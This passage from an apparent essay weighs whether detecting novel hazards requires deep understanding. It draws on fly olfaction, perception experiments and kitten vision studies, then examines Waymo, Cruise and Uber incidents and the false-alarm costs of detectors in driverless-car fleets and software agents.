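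To test their account, Dasgupta and colleagues used existing recordings in which flies were exposed to one smell repeatedly and then to a second. The more the receptor responses to the two smells differed, the more strongly MBON-α′3 responded to the second, with a correlation of 0.91. They had only a few pairs of smells, but their conclusions stayed the same when they left out any one pair.

The circuit is also fast. *A neural theory for counting memories* (2022) proposes that such circuits can keep a rough count of how often something has occurred within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while a large language model used as a monitor can take seconds.

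The strong claim that detecting novelty takes as much understanding as acting well is false for the fly. The fly has no theory of smells, and its tags come from random connections, much as the novelty signal in random network distillation comes from an untrained network.

### What the fly cannot flag

The circuit can use only what the receptors detect. Two substances that affect all 50 receptor types in the same way produce the same tag, so a poison with the same receptor pattern as ripe fruit would seem familiar to any fly that had smelled the fruit. A gas that affects none of the receptors would produce no signal. The rescaling in step 2 also removes much of the information about concentration, so a familiar smell at a dangerous strength may not register as new.

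The signal also does not indicate whether a new smell matters. *Novelty detection in early olfactory processing of the honey bee, Apis mellifera* points out that any new odour can trigger the response in the fly's circuit. A harmless perfume and a toxic vapour can make the fly equally alert, and other parts of its brain have to determine what it does next.

Dasgupta and colleagues turned the circuit into a computer program and compared its novelty scores with the true distance from each new item to the nearest stored one. For smells, the correlation was 0.657, compared with 0.537 for an earlier filter that also accounted for similarity. For a set of image features, the figures were 0.535 and 0.345. The method is therefore useful outside the fly, but these tests measure only how well a compact memory approximates distance in a given representation, not whether that distance reflects danger.

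A fly's knowledge of what matters is built into its receptors, which natural selection shaped over a very long time. Countless flies died in the process, and a designer of driverless cars cannot choose sensors that way. A false alarm is also much less serious for a fly, which loses a moment's feeding, than for a car that stops in traffic.

### Playing cards in the wrong colours

*Novelty or Surprise?* defines novelty as the absence of any representation in memory of the thing observed. The fly's circuit detects roughly this. But many oddities combine familiar parts in a way that contradicts what people expect, like the truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. A person can detect such an oddity only if they already have the expectation it contradicts.

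Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, tested how people react to such combinations. They showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five playing cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the five were trick cards, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student identified it correctly twice in a row. After every exposure, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

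Participants recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but at one second they had still failed to recognise about 10% of the trick cards.

Of the 28 students, 27 mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once. Shown a red six of spades, a student might confidently report an ordinary six of spades or an ordinary six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students reported compromises for the red trick cards, such as a purple six of spades or a black card in red light. Sixteen became confused by trick cards even when they saw them for longer than they needed to recognize normal cards, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

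These students knew playing cards well, but that understanding was not enough for them to detect the oddity quickly. Their knowledge probably slowed them down by supplying a plausible wrong answer. Vision-language models made the same kind of mistake when they gave the usual number of legs for an altered animal. The similar errors may have different causes, because the models had the whole picture to work from, while the students had a fraction of a second and mostly succeeded when they had longer.

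Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could identify it. Six complained that the symbols were upside down or reversed, which was true of the suit they thought they were seeing. Four of the six went on to recognise the card. Engineers want something similar from a novelty detector, a warning that comes before the explanation. But the students' warning depended on detailed knowledge of how the symbols sit on a card, and someone who had never seen playing cards would have found nothing wrong with a black heart.

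Experience with trick cards made a large difference:

| What the student had already seen | Exposure needed to recognise a trick card |
|---|---|
| No cards | 360 milliseconds |
| Normal cards only | 420 milliseconds |
| One trick card | 230 milliseconds |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 milliseconds |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Bruner and Postman could not fully separate the effect of trick cards from that of general practice, but practice with normal cards alone did not help. This result fits well with the middle claim, that detection needs knowledge of which differences matter. A few examples taught the students that a card's colour might not match its suit, and they then found other mismatches much faster.

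The explanation remains in dispute. Bruner and Postman believed that people resist seeing the unexpected. Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* and concluded that their own findings did not fit this interpretation. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists theirs as the only replication on record and its outcome as mixed. People may simply need longer to identify unusual things.

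### Kuhn on anomaly and expectation

The experiment became famous through Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who discussed it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn wrote that it deserved to be far better known outside psychology (reprinted in Robson, 2025, *Words Worth Noting*). He argued that an anomaly shows up only against a background of expectations, and that more precise expectations let scientists detect more anomalies.

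One of his examples is the discovery of X-rays. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with a shielded electrical tube when he noticed a screen glowing some distance away. He knew enough about the apparatus to expect nothing from the tube to reach the screen. A visitor without that knowledge would have had no reason to find the glow stranger than anything else in the room.

Precision matters because it determines how surprising a given deviation is. If a physicist expects a reading of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 10.5 is only half a standard deviation away and attracts no attention. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same reading is five standard deviations away and needs an explanation.

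If Kuhn is right that only people with a good theory can recognise what violates it, detection cannot replace the theory. But the fly detects smells that are absent from its memory without expecting anything in particular, so his claim does not cover all novelty. It applies to observations that look ordinary unless one knows what should have happened, and many of the dangers that worry safety engineers are of this kind.

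Even then, a precise expectation does not have to come from a theory. The invented car got its expectation about the height of the road from a stored map. Its designers needed a precise expectation about the right quantity, and this supports the middle claim more than the strong one.

### Radiologists who missed a gorilla

When their attention is elsewhere, people also miss things they have plenty of time to see. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In one demonstration, many people counting the passes in a basketball video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

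Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists and novices to search lung scans for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few slides of one scan. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that only four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, and none of the novices did. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed it had looked straight at it.

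Expertise was clearly not enough, but the study does not show that it hurt performance. If anything, the radiologists did slightly better, though the evidence is thin. All four successes were radiologists, but the two groups were about the same size, so chance would produce that result about one time in 16. Results from other studies are mixed. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can increase inattentional blindness.

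A gorilla in a lung makes no medical sense, and nobody had asked the radiologists to look for one. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five radiology papers on the problem, and some of them used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

In ordinary work, radiologists do find things they were not asked about, such as a lung nodule in a patient with suspected pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that this seldom happens by chance. Radiologists train to detect such findings, know what they are looking for and may have specific search strategies for them. So even experts rely on prior knowledge of what might turn up. They also face a false-alarm problem, because many of these findings turn out to need no action, and reporting them can cause needless worry and treatment.

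Human attention is limited, while a computer can process every part of an image equally, so this result does not predict how a machine would fail. It applies more directly to systems that hand doubtful cases to a person, who may also miss the oddity if they are concentrating on one task. The system could reduce this risk by marking the part of the image that triggered the alarm, if its detector can locate it.

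### Kittens raised among stripes

The students' and radiologists' eyes and brains could register the oddity. Experiments on kittens suggest that experience can affect whether an animal registers something at all. Many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond best to edges at one angle, and a normal cat has neurons for every angle.

Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. Two of the kittens spent almost 300 hours in the cylinder in their first five months. Afterwards, the researchers found no neurons in these two kittens' visual cortex that responded to the orientation at right angles to the stripes. They also found no silent patches of cortex, so the neurons had apparently adapted to the stripes instead of dying from disuse.

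The kittens' behaviour seemed to match. When someone shook a vertical stick, a kitten raised with vertical stripes came to play with it, while one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. When the stick was horizontal, only the kitten raised with horizontal stripes came to play. We would expect this if the weak claim is right that detection needs the relevant features. The kitten raised with horizontal stripes lacked the feature for vertical lines, and the vertical stick apparently did not look strange or new to it.

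Blakemore and Cooper also describe an earlier experiment by Hirsch and Spinelli, who let each kitten see vertical stripes with one eye and horizontal stripes with the other. Of 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields (the areas of view they responded to), all but one closely matched the stripes their eye had seen.

Later researchers disputed how strong the effect was. Stryker and Sherk (1975) repeated both experiments with stricter safeguards against biased sampling of neurons. They confirmed Hirsch and Spinelli's result but not the one from the striped cylinders. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999) imaged larger areas of cortex in cats raised among stripes. Up to twice as much of the surface responded to the familiar orientation as to the one at right angles, but the cats still had neurons that responded to orientations they had not seen.

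Dietterich and Guyer's comparison between image classifiers and these kittens therefore needs some care. The original result suggests that a narrow upbringing leaves no features for unfamiliar things, while the later results suggest that it leaves fewer. Cats are also born with some of this organisation, whereas a classifier that starts from random weights has to learn its features from its training data. Engineers can, however, train the classifier on broad data first.

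## Reports from driverless cars and software agents in use

Real driverless cars have had the same trouble with floods as the invented one. Most of the public record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which gives "over half a million trips each week", according to a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In some incidents, the software did not recognise a hazard. In others it did, but the car responded badly or stopped where stopping caused harm. A car can also stop when there is no hazard. A better novelty detector would reduce missed hazards and needless stops, but it would not supply the right response to a hazard.

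### Hazards the software detected

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and the current pulled it in, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo wrote that the car, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

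The car therefore did the part considered difficult in the argument against detection. Its software represented the water and even registered that the road might be impassable, but it lacked the right response. This counts against the strong claim, because the software could detect the hazard without knowing how to handle it. But it also shows that detection alone does not make a system safe.

Strictly speaking, this was not novelty detection. The software classified the flood water as potentially impassable, so Waymo's engineers must already have prepared the software to recognize flood water. Slowing down is also a sensible response to a puddle. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the depth or followed a rule against stopping on fast roads, where a stationary car is a danger.

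Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and added weather controls to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report because the company had not yet described a final remedy.

Weather controls rely partly on forecasts instead of the car to detect hazards, and forecasts can also miss them. In May, flash flooding began in Atlanta before the official advisory was issued. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute. Her car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge,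 it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

Driving into water at normal speed suggests that the software had not detected the flood or had classified it as shallow. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a broken water main, which a weather forecast would not predict.

#### An officer hidden from view

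A system can also register something important and then lose track of it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) recounts an incident from Waymo's recall filing. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* also says the car obeyed the officer and stopped completely at the line.

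A federal crash report from Austin, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision. It lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h), property damage and no reported injuries.

If the software judged the intersection only by what its sensors could detect at that moment, it represented an intersection with a hidden officer the same way as one with no officer. This is feature collapse, and it can happen even when the cameras work perfectly. A novelty detector using the same view would not have flagged the scene, because clear intersections are very familiar. The missing feature was a record of what the officer had signalled a few seconds earlier. Storing that record takes very little understanding of police work, but an engineer has to realise that the car needs it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls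 self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A similar problem occurred with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the driver had turned the lights off. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, The Straits Times reported. School buses are not novel on American roads, and the recalled cars first responded to them correctly, but their software ended that response too early.

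### Hazards the software failed to recognise

The clearest failures of recognition happened around construction zones. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in six events in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane.

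Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A failure of recognition needs a different repair from a poor choice of response. The company's filing does not establish how many of the seven cars had each problem.

The remedy addressed both. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and let remote workers help more. It also made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone, so in effect they now react to weaker evidence, but with a milder response than stopping. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

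The problem continued after this. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. If so, the three incidents on 9 November would mean the update had failed within three days.

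But the dates are uncertain. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If these are the same three cars and his date is right, their mistake came before the update, so it counts against the June remedy and not the update.

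Waymo's engineers had written software specifically for construction zones and had at least thirteen recent failures to learn from, so none of these closures was an unknown unknown. This gives some support to the strong claim, whose defenders expect each danger to need another feature. Even within one kind of danger, a closure sign on a ramp and a row of cones across a lane may need separate work. But ordinary engineering mistakes could cause the same pattern of failures, and the public filings do not show which features the software used.

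#### A police traffic break

Another incident in November involved a traffic break, which is much less common than cones. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back while, for example, someone clears debris from the road. Freedom Bunker reported that during one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car drove past stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block its path with their cars.

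In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with flashing lights probably didn't want anyone to pass.

This case gives defenders of detection some support. Hogan did not understand the situation, but it was enough that he noticed it was strange and responded cautiously. Defenders could also propose a simple rule, such as never overtaking stopped traffic, but the car would then wait indefinitely behind a parked delivery van. Hogan could tell that he should not overtake because he knew what police lights mean. That is a small part of what a driver knows, and it is the kind of knowledge that the middle claim requires.

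On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Its spokesman said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In the meantime, Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

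### When stopping does harm

A driverless car that stops can block traffic, though proposals for novelty detection usually treat stopping as the safe choice. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and Waymo's cars blocked city streets. The company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

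Waymo said in a blog post that month that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day, but the power cut produced so many requests in a short time that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

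The cars had detected the unusual situation, and their software had a suitable rule for it. The trouble arose because a single event made many cars ask for help at once, which overwhelmed the people who had to answer. Each request may have been reasonable for the car that made it. The guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor don't cover this case, because they assume that the mentor answers at every step.

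Floods caused more stoppages on 18 November 2026, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city's mayor said at least five cars still stopped on flooded streets. One blocked the lane with the least water. A passenger in another waited half an hour before remote workers could move the car to the right-hand lane.

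CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car as disabled on a flooded stretch of road. Engadget could not tell whether the cars it described were "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. If a car's motor flooded, the car failed to stop early enough, but if a working car stayed put, its detector worked and stopped it in a bad place.

In April, a Waymo car failed to stop for water, and in November, cars stopped in floodwater. They should have stopped before reaching the water, in a place where other vehicles could still get past. To do that, a car must detect the flood from some distance and find a safe place to wait. The car in Atlanta carried out a standard safety manoeuvre by pulling over, but it pulled into a flooded car park.

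Waymo avoided this problem a few days later by stopping much earlier. It suspended its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and after discussions with the mayor's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This kept its taxis from blocking intersections, but it also meant nobody could get a Waymo ride. The decision relied on meteorologists and city officials who understood what was coming.

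#### Cruise in 2023

In an earlier case, pulling over did far worse harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over towards the side of the road.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after a side impact because it clears the road. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not classify or track them.

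The car detected that something had gone wrong and carried out the response its designers had prepared. A stronger alarm would have helped only if it had also kept the car where it was. To choose between staying and moving, the software needed to recognise that a person was under the car.

No single fallback is right everywhere, and regulators now sometimes require cars to drive away rather than stop. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency and require any already inside to leave. A car that responds to every unfamiliar scene by stopping where it is would break this rule and might block a fire engine.

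### The cost of needless stops

Incident reports contain few clear examples of cars that stopped for no reason, since such a stop usually causes no crash and leads to no recall. One can still estimate how many of these stops are likely in a fleet the size of Waymo's.

Suppose the fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, one trip in 10,000 involves a dangerous novelty, and the detector decides once per trip. Then 50 trips a week are dangerous, and a detector that catches 95% of them finds about 48. The number of needless stops depends on how often it flags the other 499,950 trips.

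| Share of ordinary trips flagged | Needless stops per week | Alarms that are real | AUROC required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 25,000 | 1 in 527 | 0.990 |
| 1% | About 5,000 | 1 in 106 | 0.998 |
| 0.01% | About 50 | About 1 in 2 | 0.9999 |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate implied by FPR@95 in its usual sense. The last column assumes that scores for ordinary and dangerous trips follow bell curves of the same width. In the last row, their averages have to be about 5.4 standard deviations apart. The bird classifier had an AUROC of 0.680 for new species closely related to known ones. Even results that look nearly perfect in a research paper could mean thousands of needless stops a week.

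The table also assumes that the detector makes only one decision per trip. A car that checks the scene twice a second for 15 minutes makes 1,800 decisions. If the checks were independent, flagging only 0.01% of ordinary trips would require a false alarm rate of about one in 18 million checks. The real requirement is less strict because a scene hardly changes in half a second, so the checks are not independent, but it is still much stricter than the table suggests.

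No one knows whether dangerous novelties occur on one trip in 10,000. If they were a hundred times rarer, there would be one every two weeks. Even the detector in the last row would then raise about 105 false alarms for each danger it caught.

#### Could people check the alarms?

False alarms are less of a problem if each one leads to a quick check by a person instead of a long stop. Spread evenly over the week, 25,000 false alarms come to about 149 an hour. If a remote worker needs two minutes for each, five people on duty at a time could just about keep up, which a company with thousands of cars can afford.

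The power cut shows why the average can mislead. If one event caused 1,000 cars to ask for help at about the same time, the same five people would need 400 minutes to answer them all. A company could employ more people for such days, but it would have to pay them to sit idle on ordinary days. The five people may also miss a dangerous scene after seeing hundreds of harmless ones, as most of the radiologists missed the gorilla.

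#### Uber's one-second delay

Trying to suppress false alarms can also make a system more dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes in detail what the software did.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The board said the probable cause of the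 crash was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone.

The changing classifications were a sign that something was unusual. A simple rule to slow down whenever the label of an object ahead keeps changing might have saved a life, and it would have required no knowledge of people pushing bicycles. Uber would still have had to find out how often labels change on ordinary drives. If they changed every few minutes, the rule would have caused the needless braking that the delay was meant to prevent.

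#### Software agents

The same arithmetic applies to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking many actions. Suppose a task takes 200 actions and a detector checks each one. If the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, the chance that the agent finishes an ordinary task without a false alarm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 98%.

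Defenders of detection have an easier case with software agents than with cars, because a paused agent doesn't block a road and can often wait until someone reads its question. But stopping partway through a task can still do damage. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and stops halfway, some customers may temporarily disappear from both. The designer has to know which actions belong together, or let the agent stop only at safe points. People who are asked frequently also learn to approve requests without reading them.

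### What incident reports leave out

These reports are a poor basis for estimating how well any detector works. Companies rarely publish the internal scores that would show whether a system registered a hazard. In the two recall forms from 2026, the field for the cause is blank, although Waymo gives some explanation elsewhere in each. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, has "NR" in the same field. The form doesn't show whether the sensors missed a thin chain or the software detected a chain but ignored it, and these two failures would support different versions of the argument.

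Successful detections seldom become news. The count of 7,000 dark intersections is a rare exception, and Waymo had an obvious reason to publish it. Without such counts, nobody outside the company can work out what share of unusual situations its cars handle well. The eleven entries into closed lanes happened over a period in which the fleet made nearly three million trips, at half a million a week. Only some of those trips used freeways, and fewer still passed a closed lane, so the relevant failure rate could be much higher than eleven in three million.

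Overall safety figures are more favourable to the cars. Rivers cites Waymo's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though the company has a commercial interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The newspaper later reported that the vast majority of incidents involving the cars caused no injuries.

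A car can also avoid crashing when its software has misread the situation. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents led to a collision, perhaps because the cars were good at avoiding anything directly in front of them or because no worker happened to be there. Crash figures leave out blocked intersections and passengers stranded in floodwater. The figures also average over all kinds of driving, so a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still do worse on a flooded street.
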